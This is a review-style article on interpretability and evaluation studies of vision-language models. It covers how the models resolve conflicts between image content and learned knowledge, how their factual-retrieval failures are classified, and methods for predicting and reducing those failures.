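VLMs often get an object's usual colour wrong when the picture shows it in a different one. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) showed three VLMs the recoloured objects in the Visual-Counterfact dataset. When the question was about "this" strawberry, all three named the colour in the picture more than 80% of the time. When it was about "most" strawberries, they gave the usual colour 84% to 87% of the time with an ordinary picture, but only 38% to 47% of the time with a recoloured one.

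*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used the "here" and "usually" questions and found the same weakness in five models. The models answered the "usually" question correctly 92% to 96% of the time with ordinary pictures, but only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time with recoloured ones. Recolouring lowered accuracy on the "here" question by at most 7.3 percentage points.

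Models can also make the opposite error and favour what they have learned over the picture. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, asked ten models questions such as "What color is the banana?" about a picture of a blue banana. The question is about the banana in the picture, so the model should answer "blue". In the final layer, the pictured colour outscored the usual colour in 96% of 493 cases for the two best models, but in 58% for the smaller version of InternVL2.

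### Whether the model registered the colour

When a model calls a blue banana yellow, it may have failed to register the blue, or it may have registered it and answered from learned knowledge anyway. To find out which, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on the original and recoloured pictures and measured how far apart its internal states were. They took these measurements in the layers before the logit lens first showed "blue" reliably ahead of "yellow", which happened 36% to 71% of the way through the network.

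The distance was about the same whether the model went on to answer from the picture or from learned knowledge. Six of the ten models showed no reliable difference, and in three of the other four, the states differed slightly more when the model gave the wrong colour. Linear probes gave a similar result. At a tenth of the network's depth, probes on the seven smaller models scored at least 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and their confidence was as high on the failures as on the successes.

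This is good evidence that in most of these failures the model does register that the picture has changed, but weaker evidence that its states encode the colour itself. The researchers acknowledge that their measures could reflect features that merely accompany the recolouring, and that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test.

They also found that, across the seven smaller models, the final gap between the scores of the two answers predicted how often a model followed the image (rank correlation 0.847), but the strength of encoding did not (0.198). The first correlation is less informative than it looks. A model counts as following the image when the picture's colour has the higher final score, so a model with a larger average gap in favour of the picture will almost inevitably follow the image more often.

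The second correlation is based on only seven models, and the distances are hard to compare between them. The distance was 3.8 in LLaVA-NeXT and 178.6 in Janus-Pro, and much of that difference may come from the scale of each network's internal values. Comparing successes and failures within each model avoids this problem, so it supports the researchers' conclusion better than either correlation.

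### What patching every token can show

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then used activation patching on 100 pictures for each of nine models. They ran a model on the blue banana and, at one layer, overwrote its states with those from its run on the yellow banana. Overwriting the states of all the tokens changed the answer from the picture's colour to the usual colour in 60% to 84% of cases, but overwriting only the last token's states did so in 0% to 1%.

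The figure is high almost entirely because of the experiment's design. The question was the same in both runs, so once every state at a layer comes from the yellow-banana run, the remaining layers repeat that run and produce its answer. This would happen at any layer, so the result can't show that the chosen layer is special. It also doesn't show that the model used learned knowledge, because "yellow" is the colour in the second picture too.

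Patching only the visual tokens changed 51% to 84% of answers, while patching only the text tokens changed 0% to 2%, so the visual tokens still determined the colour in the answer at that depth. The smaller Qwen2-VL was a partial exception. Patching its visual tokens changed 57 answers out of 100, compared with 82 for all the tokens, so some of the information had probably already reached the text tokens.

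### Heads that bring in learned knowledge

Lietzow and colleagues kept the blue strawberry in both runs and changed the question. They swapped states between the "here" and "usually" runs at the last token of the prompt, first for whole layers and then for individual attention heads and MLP blocks. Most heads had almost no effect, but between 2.5% and 4.8% stood out. Most of these were "promoting" heads, whose states pushed the answer towards that of the run they came from.

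To test whether the models needed the promoting heads, which made up about 1.6% to 3.8% of the heads in each model, the researchers set these heads' outputs to zero at the last token. This changed 68% to 96% of the answers drawn from learned knowledge, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those drawn from the image. The researchers conclude that the models follow the image by default, and that a small set of heads has to override this before a model can give the usual colour.

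The table shows the results by model. As a check, the researchers also chose the heads by keeping the question fixed and changing the picture, and the last column shows those results.

| Model | Accuracy on "usually": ordinary picture | Accuracy on "usually": recoloured picture | Promoting heads | Answers changed ("usually" / "here"): heads chosen by changing the question | Answers changed ("usually" / "here"): heads chosen by changing the picture |
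|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 95.1% | 17.7% | 9 of 576 | 84.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.7% | 55.7% | 21 of 784 | 68.4% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.7% | 21.7% | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% / 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 91.7% | 32.4% | 8 of 208 | 95.9% / 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 93.0% | 44.6% | 12 of 672 | 88.7% / 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

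Because the researchers chose heads that respond to a change of question, their selection would include any heads that encode whether the question contains "usually" or "here". Switching those off could remove the request for the usual colour, so that the model simply describes the picture. In that case, the heads would carry the request and not the fact about strawberries. Lietzow and colleagues accept that the asymmetry may partly reflect how the model handles the two prompts.

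In the check, switching off the heads chosen by changing the picture altered many more "here" answers than "usually" answers in the Qwen and LLaVA models, so following the image also depends on particular heads. Lietzow and colleagues stress that even the largest of these effects, 40.6%, is well below the 68% to 96% for learned knowledge. This supports a weaker version of their claim, in which the picture reaches the answer through more heads that can substitute for one another.

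The researchers distinguish writing heads from routing heads within the original set. Writing heads, which are in the late layers, directly raise the scores of the colour words, while routing heads affect the answer without doing so. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, routing heads paid less attention to the visual tokens under the "usually" question. In PaliGemma, their attention hardly changed, so the difference must lie in the information they read.

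The models also differed in how redundant their heads were. In PaliGemma-3B, switching off a single head changed 58.7% of the "usually" answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no single head changed more than 9.4%, but switching off the 21 heads together changed 68.4%. Testing one head at a time would therefore have missed most of the mechanism in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

All of these figures come from the 73 to 212 objects per model, out of 467, for which the model answered both questions correctly. They show how a model reports the usual colour despite the picture, but they don't directly show what goes wrong when it answers "blue" to both questions, which is more common, at least for the smaller models.

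### Why patching the last token fails in one study and works in another

Lietzow and colleagues based their analysis on the last token, where Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had found almost no effect. The first group changed the question and the second changed the picture, but this difference may not explain the conflicting results, because patching the last token also worked when Lietzow and colleagues changed the picture and kept the question fixed. In that test, patching worked in a window of 7 to 16 layers that began between 52% and 76% of the way through the network.

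Depth is a likelier explanation. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched a single layer in each model, just before the picture's colour overtook the usual one: layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 19 of 32 in InternVL2 and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. The LLaVA-1.5 layer is shallower than any of the windows that Lietzow and colleagues found with recoloured objects, and the other two are near the depths where those windows begin. After a patch at these depths, the last token can still receive the colour from the visual tokens in later layers, which would undo the patch. At the final layer, patching the last token has to work because its state alone determines the answer.

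The choice of what to change may still affect the result. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also has 28 layers, inserting the last token's state from the "here" run changed half of the "usually" answers by layer 18, where patching the last token had almost no effect in Qwen2-VL. The last token may receive information about which question to answer before it receives the colour, so a change of question would have an effect there at an earlier layer. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

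The studies also seem to disagree about which answer comes first. Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens on LLaVA-NeXT and often saw the usual colour rise in the middle-to-late layers, then the picture's colour overtake it near the end. Lietzow and colleagues found that states from the "here" run could determine the answer 3 to 19 layers earlier than states from the "usually" run, and concluded that visual information appears first.

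But a swap tests whether a state still determines the answer after the later layers have added to it. If attention heads keep adding blue from the picture, a state that already favours red will make the model answer "red" only if the experimenter inserts it very late. Red could then appear first in the logit lens and still need a late swap to become the answer. No experiment has tested this explanation, but it would make the two results compatible.

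### Steering a model towards one source

If the two behaviours correspond to different internal states, an experimenter should be able to push a model from one to the other. Golovanevsky and colleagues did this with a steering vector, which they add to the model's state while it answers. They showed the model each recoloured picture $i$ with the "this" question and with the "most" question, and averaged the difference between the two states of the last token at layer $l$ over all $D$ pictures:

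$$S^{(l)} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h^{(l)}_{i,\,\text{this}} - h^{(l)}_{i,\,\text{most}}\right)$$

Adding $S$ to the last token over several layers pushes the model towards the image, and subtracting it pushes the model towards learned knowledge. Steering towards the image changed 90% to 94% of the colour answers that had followed learned knowledge, while steering towards learned knowledge changed 46% to 57% of those that had followed the image. Steering towards the image also changed more answers when the question was which of two objects was bigger. The colour results fit the idea that the model takes colours from the picture by default.

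Nooralahzadeh and colleagues got much smaller gains from a different vector, the average difference between states for recoloured and ordinary pictures. They added it to every token, because adding it to the last token alone had no effect. It worked best in the early layers, before the competition between the two answers had developed. A more selective version, which altered 100 features identified by a second network, worked best on InternVL2, where it corrected 14 of 293 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. Golovanevsky and colleagues' vector probably did better at the last token because it encodes the difference between two requests and was added in the middle-to-late layers, where the answer forms at that token.

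In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) steered individual attention heads in LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma-3-12B. They used the WHOOPS-AHA! dataset, which pairs unfinished sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the" with pictures that contradict the expected ending, in this case a wolf howling at the sun. From the text alone, the models preferred the expected word, "moon" in this example. With the picture, they still preferred the expected word in only about a quarter of cases.

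The researchers used the logit lens to pick the 20 heads that most favoured the learned word and the 20 that most favoured the word matching the picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, the second group gave 61% of its attention to the visual tokens, compared with 29% for the first. They then multiplied the first group's attention to text by $1+\lambda$ and the second group's attention to the image by $1-\lambda$. Positive values of $\lambda$ raised the share of cases in which the model favoured the learned word to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and 83% in Gemma. Reversing the sign lowered LLaVA-NeXT's share to 16%. Applying the same scaling to 100 random heads had little effect.

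These percentages overstate how well the model can be made to answer from memory. The score compares only two words, so "moon" can rank above "sun" while both rank below other words. At $\lambda = 3$, the strongest setting the researchers considered usable, the learned word's average rank in LLaVA-NeXT fell from 3rd to 31st among all the words the model could produce. The multiplier on image attention is also −2 at that setting, so the heads subtract the picture's information instead of ignoring it, and the model never subtracts it on its own.

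Ortu and colleagues argue that the image-following heads deal specifically with conflict and are not general-purpose vision heads. When they removed these heads' attention to the picture, accuracy didn't change on an ordinary test of which objects were present (87% for LLaVA-NeXT and 84% for Gemma). But other heads could have supplied the same information, just as the question tokens can take over when researchers block the last token's access to the image. The models can therefore answer ordinary questions without these heads, but may still normally use them.

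The evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger. When Ortu and colleagues repeated their search on recoloured objects, they found 13 of LLaVA-NeXT's 20 image-following heads and 14 of Gemma's again. Lietzow and colleagues ran the reverse test, with scenes such as a snowplow clearing sand, and found most of their promoting heads again. Switching off the heads found on these scenes changed 38% to 59% of the answers based on learned knowledge and 4% to 14% of those based on the image. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable scenes, and in LLaVA-NeXT the difference could be due to chance.

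### Counts go the other way

Models do not default to the picture for every kind of question. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) showed 16 VLMs pictures such as a rabbit with four ears and asked how many ears it had. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal animals and objects to 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered pictures. In about 77% of their errors, the models gave the usual count. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on the altered ones.

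Models gave the usual count far more often when a part was missing, such as a leg (64% to 67% of the time), than when there were extra parts (22% to 36%). A missing leg leaves little to see, unlike a blue strawberry, which shows its colour over its whole surface. Results also vary by type of question. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, a 2026 benchmark of edited images, GPT-5 gave the usual answer to 84.5% of counting questions but only 14.5% of questions about industrial images. A default measured on colours may therefore reflect how visible the evidence is more than a general preference for the picture or learned knowledge.

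In the counting study, replacing the name in the question with a general word, such as "parrot" with "animal", changed the results very little. The models must have recognised the parrot from the picture, and that was enough for them to recall the usual count. The colour questions can't show this, because "What color is a strawberry usually?" names the strawberry, so a model can retrieve "red" from the word without connecting the picture to the fact.

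### From strawberries to named people and places

Facts about the usual colour, size or count of a kind of object appear constantly in text and pictures, while the year a particular tower opened appears much less often. An altered photograph also can't easily contradict that year, because it isn't visible. The tower's city would be easier to contradict. For example, someone could edit the Space Needle into a view of Paris and ask "Which city does this picture show?" and "Which city is this building really in?" Switching off the promoting heads during the second question would show whether recalling a fact about a pictured landmark depends on the same heads as recalling the colour of strawberries. Neither Lietzow and colleagues nor Ortu and colleagues tested facts of this kind.

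Paraselli and colleagues used named celebrities, buildings and artworks, but the conflict in their experiments came from a false statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", not from the picture. They kept only entities the model could identify and facts it had learned.

Models were often more likely to stick to the learned fact when they saw the entity than when they read its name. Asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the learned answer in 2% of cases with the name and 83% with the photograph. Asked who made a painting or sculpture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the learned answer in 4% of cases with the name and 52% with the image. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no difference. Three of the models still had a gap of 16 to 31 percentage points when asked to reason step by step before answering.

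The researchers explain this by the order in which the model processes the prompt. When they stopped the tokens of a name from attending to the false statement, the models shifted strongly back towards the learned fact, largely through the MLP blocks at those tokens. Early attention to the statement evidently weakens recall of the fact at the name's tokens. The same intervention on a photograph had only a small effect because, they argue, the model identifies the pictured entity too late for the statement to interfere. The models accepted the false statement more often when it came with the same photograph as the question, but a different photograph of the same entity had less effect.

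Clues in the photographs may account for part of the gap. A clue that supports the learned answer would make the false statement harder to accept, even if recall worked the same way for both versions. The gap was largest for occupations, countries and artists, which clothing, architecture or painting style can suggest. It was at or near zero in every model for birth years, which a picture rarely reveals, and small in most models for an artwork's current location. The Ministral models and Qwen2.5-VL-32B are partial exceptions, since they also showed gaps for a building's completion date or architect.

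Edited versions of famous photographs provide the most direct conflict between a picture and knowledge of named people. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on such images, including 132 in which a synthetic face replaced that of a public figure. When asked who was in the picture, six models named the original person at least half of the time, and one did so in 72.7% of its answers. The name could not have come from the face, but it was not a wholly unreasonable answer, because the body, clothes and setting still belonged to the original photograph.

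A second test makes poor vision a less likely explanation. Shown the faces alone, Kimi K3 could tell the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases, but it still judged the full photograph authentic in 63.6% of those cases. Another set of photographs was edited to include someone who could not have been there. When the familiar scene was cropped out, leaving the edited region and a caption with the event and date, more of the models' explanations identified the edit. This happened in all 21 models that usually recognised the photographs and detected at least a tenth of the edits. Recognising the scene seems to make models less likely to check the details against what they know.

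Models did better when the edit replaced one public figure with another. Kimi K3 detected 70.5% of these swaps, compared with 30.3% of the synthetic faces. A blue strawberry or a second famous face shows an alternative answer the model can name, whereas an unknown face contradicts what the model has learned without supplying another name. The picture's strong influence in the colour experiments may depend on such an alternative, which questions about what a photographed person did or where a building stands rarely provide.

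## Predicting and reducing failures of retrieval

A VLM can give the same wrong answer for different reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. Suppose a user shows a VLM a photograph of the Space Needle, asks which city the building is in, and gets the answer "Toronto". The model may have mistaken the tower for the CN Tower (misrecognition). It may have recognised the Space Needle but never learned where it is (a missing fact). It may have recognised the tower and learned the fact but failed to connect the two (a linking failure). Or someone may have edited the tower into a view of Toronto, and the picture overrode what the model had learned.

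### Telling the failures apart

The traveller can tell the cases apart by asking what the building is, asking which city the Space Needle is in without showing a picture, and repeating the original question with an ordinary photograph of the tower.

| Failure | Names the building correctly | Answers correctly from the name alone | Answers correctly from an ordinary photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrecognition | No | Either | No |
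| Missing fact | Yes | No | No |
| Linking failure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Override by the image | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A follow-up question that names the subject has to leave out the photograph, because an edited picture could mislead the model again. Vo and colleagues kept the photograph, so they would have counted such an error as a fact the model lacked. This probably affected few of their cases, because their pictures were ordinary.

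For colours, asking the "usually" question of Lietzow and colleagues with both an ordinary and a recoloured picture can identify an override. If a model answers correctly only with the ordinary picture, it has the fact but has followed the recoloured picture. Researchers have reduced such errors by changing a model's internal states, which users cannot do, but someone who wants the general fact can ask without the picture.

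The opposite error, giving the usual colour when the question is about the picture, seems to become rarer as models grow. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the pictured colour outscored the usual one in 58% of cases in the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 and 87% in the 26-billion version. In Qwen2-VL, the share rose from 75% with 7 billion parameters to 96% with 72 billion. This helps with questions about what a picture shows, but it doesn't make the model more reliable on questions about what is normally true.

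### How common each failure is

Vo and colleagues sorted the errors of four VLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They took questions from PopVQA and from a collection about plant and animal species, and removed any that one of the models could answer with a white canvas in place of the picture. The best scores on the remaining questions were 34.9% for PopVQA and 20.8% for the species collection.

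Missing facts were usually the largest group of errors, at about 37% of all PopVQA questions and 51% to 64% of the species questions. Linking failures made up 14% to 21% of PopVQA questions and 13% to 21% of species questions. Misrecognition varied most between models, from 9% to 23% on PopVQA and from 6% to 26% on the species questions. Every model got at least 65% of the PopVQA questions wrong, so linking failures made up at most about a third of any model's errors on that dataset.

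In newer models that write out their reasoning before answering, misrecognition seems to be the main problem. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B on 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, a benchmark whose questions refer to their subjects only through pictures. GPT-6 Luna read each wrong answer and its reasoning and judged whether the model had mistaken the subject for something else. On average, it attributed 76.3% of the errors to misrecognition. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models answered 84.9% of these questions correctly.

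Multiplying the two figures gives 0.763 × 0.849, or about 0.65, so supplying the name would have corrected roughly 65% of all errors. This is an estimate, because both figures are averages over the four models and the product of two averages can differ from the average of the products. In about 12% of errors, the model misrecognised the subject and also got the answer wrong when given the name. In the remaining 24%, the model recognised the subject correctly. Min and colleagues report the name test only for misrecognised subjects, so linking failures could account for none, some or all of that 24%.

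Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree about the most common failure. Vo and colleagues checked recognition with a yes-or-no test, which is easier than naming the subject, so they may have counted some misrecognised subjects as recognised. Many of their questions were also obscure, such as one about the habitat of the West Indian fuzzy chiton, a marine mollusc. The models that Min and colleagues tested could write down the subject's name before answering, which may have prevented many linking failures.

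For someone using a reasoning model, the name is therefore the first thing to check. If the model is small and the subject is obscure, the model may well not know the fact even if the name is right.

### Why the studies that discard misrecognised pictures are compatible

The finding that most errors come from misrecognition is compatible with the large losses that Ashok and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues found after correct recognition. These three groups discarded every picture whose subject the model got wrong, so they measured how often recall fails once recognition has succeeded and did not measure the rate of misrecognition.

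For example, suppose a model is asked 100 questions about pictured subjects and recognises 60 of the subjects. It gives the requested fact for 50 of those 60 when told the subject's name, but for only 35 of those 50 when shown the picture. Of its 65 errors with pictures, 40 are misrecognitions (62%), 10 are missing facts and 15 are linking failures. A study that discarded the 40 misrecognised pictures would report an accuracy of 83% with names and 58% with pictures. It would correctly identify linking as a serious weakness, even though misrecognition caused most of the errors.

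Ashok and colleagues found the largest loss of this kind. They tested seven VLMs on questions that had passed all three of their checks. The models answered an average of 84.7% correctly when the question named the subject and the picture was uninformative, and 42.1% when only the picture identified the subject. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. Requiring an exact match lowered the scores to 52.9% and 23.9%, a proportionally similar gap.

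Part of the gap comes from the sums with handwritten digits, on which the models scored 98.7% when the digit was in the text and 31.3% when it was in the picture. Adding 17 to a pictured digit does not require recalling a learned fact about an entity. If the averages give equal weight to every combination of model and dataset, the scores without the sums are about 79% for text and 46% for pictures.

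The researchers also report a wide gap for GPT-4o, although it lost only four points in the comparison by Venhoff and colleagues. Some of the questions, such as the one about the Dalton Highway, may be the cause.

Even so, the results suggest that a model that names the subject correctly may still answer the question wrongly. Someone who has confirmed that the model recognises the subject should ask again with the subject's name written in the question.

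### Attention, confidence and probes as warnings

Asking several follow-up questions every time would be slow, so researchers have looked for internal signals that an answer is likely to be wrong. Basu and colleagues found that when LLaVA answered correctly, attention in layers 16 and 17 made larger contributions from the words that refer to the picture to the end of the prompt. They used the average contribution from the two layers as a score to predict errors.

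They judged this score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the Known questions, the attention score had an AUROC of 0.63. The model's own confidence, the probability it gives to the token it generates, did better at 0.76.

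The attention score can be computed before the last 15 layers run, but this saves only part of the computation in one forward pass. If a user can see the model's probabilities, confidence is a better warning of failure than the attention score. Neither measure can be used to tell whether the model lacks the fact or has misrecognised the subject.

Ashok and colleagues tried to detect linking failures specifically, again in a LLaVA model. Using the logit lens, they found that the final answer usually gained most of its probability in layers 15 to 25 when linking succeeded, and later when it failed. They trained a linear probe on the state of the last token at layer 20 to predict whether linking had failed.

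The probe was right in 92.6% of cases on landmarks, 94.6% on food, 98.1% on everyday objects from CIFAR100 and 99.3% on digits. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 52.8%, 66.5%, 64.0% and 81.5% of cases, respectively. A second baseline flagged answers with high perplexity, meaning that the model gave low probabilities to the words it produced, and was right in 55% to 68% of cases.

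These accuracies may be too high, because Ashok and colleagues paired each question with five pictures of the same entity. If pictures for one question were in both the training set and the test set, the probe could have learned which questions tend to fail. When they applied a probe to OK-VQA without retraining it, it was only 64.3% accurate, compared with 60.2% for perplexity and 51.3% for always guessing the more common outcome.

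### What a warning is worth

A system can use such a warning to decline the questions it is likely to get wrong. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If it answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 24 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 40%. Risk usually falls as the system declines more questions, so a useful warning has to improve either coverage or risk without worsening the other.

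Ashok and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions, each time training the probe only on other sets. The table gives coverage first and risk second.

| Test questions | Perplexity | Probe | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 43.5% / 22.9% | 52.4% / 23.2% | 52.1% / 22.3% |
| Food101 | 56.8% / 15.9% | 59.2% / 16.8% | 60.4% / 15.9% |
| Landmarks | 51.9% / 29.4% | 54.3% / 31.1% | 53.8% / 29.3% |
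| OK-VQA | 58.0% / 42.1% | 66.6% / 39.2% | 59.0% / 41.5% |

The probe alone raised coverage on every set, but it also raised risk on the first three. Averaging its predictions with those from perplexity removed most of the extra risk. On food, risk still rose from 15.85% to 15.90%.

By the study's own figures, the combined method raised coverage by about 3.8 percentage points on average and lowered risk by about 0.3. The abstract credits the probes with absolute improvements of 7.87% in coverage and 0.9% in risk, but these are averages of relative changes for the combined method.

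On OK-VQA, about 41% of the answers that passed the combined filter were still wrong, compared with roughly half of all answers before filtering. The absence of a warning therefore does not confirm that an answer is correct.

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks, or probes, to predict a VLM's errors before it began to answer. They used eight VLMs and 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. Probes on the question's last token at the final layer reached an average AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC was 0.86 on questions about visible attributes but only 0.69 on questions about knowledge and identity, although the models got 21% of those questions wrong.

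The overall figure also combines types of question with error rates ranging from about 6% to 47%, so a probe could get part of its score from detecting the type of question. That would be little help in deciding which of two answers about landmarks to trust.

Vo and colleagues also tried to predict the kind of failure. They scored their probes by PR-AUC, which is high when a probe detects most of the target cases with few false alarms. Its chance level is the share of target cases in the data. Probes on the last eight tokens of the prompt predicted whether a model would answer correctly about a recognised subject, with an average score of 62.7 against a chance level of 29.6. The model's confidence scored 30.0, about the same as chance, so the advantage that Basu and colleagues found for confidence in LLaVA may not hold for other models.

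Distinguishing missing facts from linking failures was harder. The best probe scored 53.5 against a reported chance level of 49.8, and Vo and colleagues call the signal weak. That chance level is puzzling because linking failures were at most 36% of these cases in any model, so chance should be lower unless the researchers balanced the two groups. A user could not yet rely on such a probe to decide whether to rephrase a question or look up the answer.

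Probes trained on PopVQA and tested on the species questions scored 51.9 at predicting correct answers. Probes that detected unrecognised subjects transferred better, scoring 74.7.

A probe may also learn which questions are hard for models in general, and so reveal little about the particular model. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested this by predicting one model's accuracy on different kinds of image task from the internal states of that model and of two others. GLM-4.6V-Flash was the only model whose own states predicted its accuracy, with a partial correlation of 0.44. The other two models' states predicted it nearly as well, at 0.35 and 0.33, and the difference could be due to chance. The experiment covered whole kinds of task, so it doesn't show that warnings about single answers fail in the same way. Studies of linking failures could adopt the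 same check.

### Writing the name before the answer

Users can put the subject's name in the question or ask the model to name the subject first. Once a model has written "the Space Needle", those words become input tokens and pass through every layer, so the early MLP blocks can retrieve facts about the name as they would in a text-only model.

Venhoff and colleagues tested this by repeating their benchmark with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy with pictures rose in 13 of the 14 VLMs. The table shows eight of them, giving the score for a direct answer and then the score with reasoning. Where a VLM has a text counterpart, the scores with names come from that counterpart.

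| Model | With picture | With name |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 56% → 71% | 68% → 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 36% → 48% | 41% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% → 43% | 30% → 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28% → 37% | 44% → 45% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 23% → 28% | 41% → 46% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19% → 18% | 30% → 35% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% → 46% | 40% → 41% |
| GPT-4o | 73% → 79% | 77% → 79% |

Reasoning cut the gap between pictures and names from 12 points to 1 in Pixtral-Large. In LLaVA-MORE it helped equally with both, so the gap stayed at 18 points. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the gap widened because the model gained five points with names and lost one with pictures. The researchers attribute the loss to less structured responses.

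Reasoning does more than close the gap. Gemma-3-12B started with no gap but still gained six points with pictures, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B ended up scoring eight points higher with pictures than its text counterpart did with names. Reasoning may help these models combine the name with clues that only the picture contains.

The benchmark includes only subjects that the model had named correctly, so it doesn't test what happens when the model writes down the wrong name. Reasoning could then lead it to recall accurate facts about the wrong building. Ashok and colleagues add that a model describing a picture with many objects may leave out the one that matters, and that the extra text makes each answer take more computation. They suggest including factual questions in the projector's training, so that a picture can prompt recall directly, but they didn't test this.

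Users of a capable model would benefit from asking for the name and the reasoning, and reading the name before accepting the answer. A separate question that contains the name would work better with a model as weak as LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### Finding the distinctive detail

If a reasoning model gets the name wrong, more reasoning may not help unless the model detects the right detail. Min and colleagues give the example of an aerial photograph of the Dead Sea. Qwen3.5-9B relied on the lake's shape and identified it as the Sea of Galilee, although the rectangular evaporation ponds at the southern end point to the Dead Sea.

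To measure how much such details matter, the researchers collected pictures that a model identified correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so it evidently could recognise the subject. For each picture, they took one failed attempt and found the first wrong name in the model's reasoning. They inserted either a distinctive clue, a general description of the picture or nothing just before it, then let the model continue.

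The clue raised the share of correct names by 13.3 percentage points compared with inserting nothing, while the description raised it by only 2.1. When inserted just after the wrong name, the clue still raised the share by 7.2 points, but the description lowered it by 0.7.

The design of the comparison favours the clue. A more capable model was given the correct answers and proposed the clues, and the researchers kept only those from which GPT-6 Luna could name the subject without the picture. The experiment therefore shows how much a decisive detail helps once someone has found it. Users who know something distinctive about a subject may do better to mention it, since a longer description of the scene is unlikely to help much.

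A model could give the right name for a picture in one attempt and a wrong name in another. Asking again in a new conversation and comparing the names is therefore an easy check, although a model can also make the same mistake every time.

Min and colleagues then trained two models to look for such clues themselves. Their method, ClueRL, builds on a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces eight responses to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. ClueRL adds a second reward for the words that state a clue. For a token $t$ among the tokens $S_i$ that state a clue in response $i$, the training signal is

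$$A_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i + \lambda\,\frac{\bar{L}}{|S_i|}\,\hat{A}^{c}_i$$

Here $\hat{A}_i$ measures how the correctness of response $i$ compares with the rest of the group, and $\hat{A}^c_i$ does the same for whether the response mentions a clue. $\bar{L}$ is the average length of a response, $|S_i|$ is the number of tokens that state the clue, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second reward. Tokens outside the clue receive only $\hat{A}_i$. If a 20-token clue appears when responses average 2,000 tokens, the factor $\bar{L}/|S_i|$ multiplies the second reward by 100. The model can therefore learn from finding a useful clue even when its final answer was wrong.

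Averaged over three benchmarks, accuracy in naming subjects rose slightly, from 32.6% to 34.5% in Qwen3.5-4B and from 35.6% to 37.7% in Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy on questions about facts rose by 2.0 and 1.6 points respectively, although the training had included only questions about names. Rewarding only correct answers produced between 44% and 70% of each gain, and the clue reward added between 0.6 and 0.9 points.

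Qwen3.5-9B's score on ViQuAE's factual questions rose from 55.9% to 58.3% after training. If the averages from the error analysis hold for this model, supplying the correct names would have raised its score by roughly 29 points. Such a model will therefore probably still make most of the same recognition errors. Min and colleagues add that the training does not stop a model from hallucinating clues, and that better recognition could make it easier to identify people in photographs.

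### Supplying help from outside

Neither reasoning nor a clue can retrieve a fact that the model never learned. Editing could add the fact to the weights, but edits made through pictures often don't carry over to text. Vo and colleagues instead used their probes to choose the kind of help each question needed, and had GPT-5 provide it. GPT-5 repaired degraded pictures, identified unrecognised subjects, rewrote questions to include the subject's name or supplied short facts. The original VLM then answered the question again.

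Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most settings, the largest part of the gain came from supplying facts, so the gain reflects GPT-5's knowledge as well as how well the probes chose the right help. The rewritten questions contained no new facts, so any gain from them is better evidence that the VLM could recall what it had learned once it had the name.

When GPT-5 supplied facts or rewrote a question, it relied on the name the VLM had given. If the VLM had misrecognised the subject and the probes had missed the error, GPT-5 would have supplied facts about the wrong subject. Even with all this help, the models answered 36% to 45% of the PopVQA questions and more than half of the species questions wrongly.
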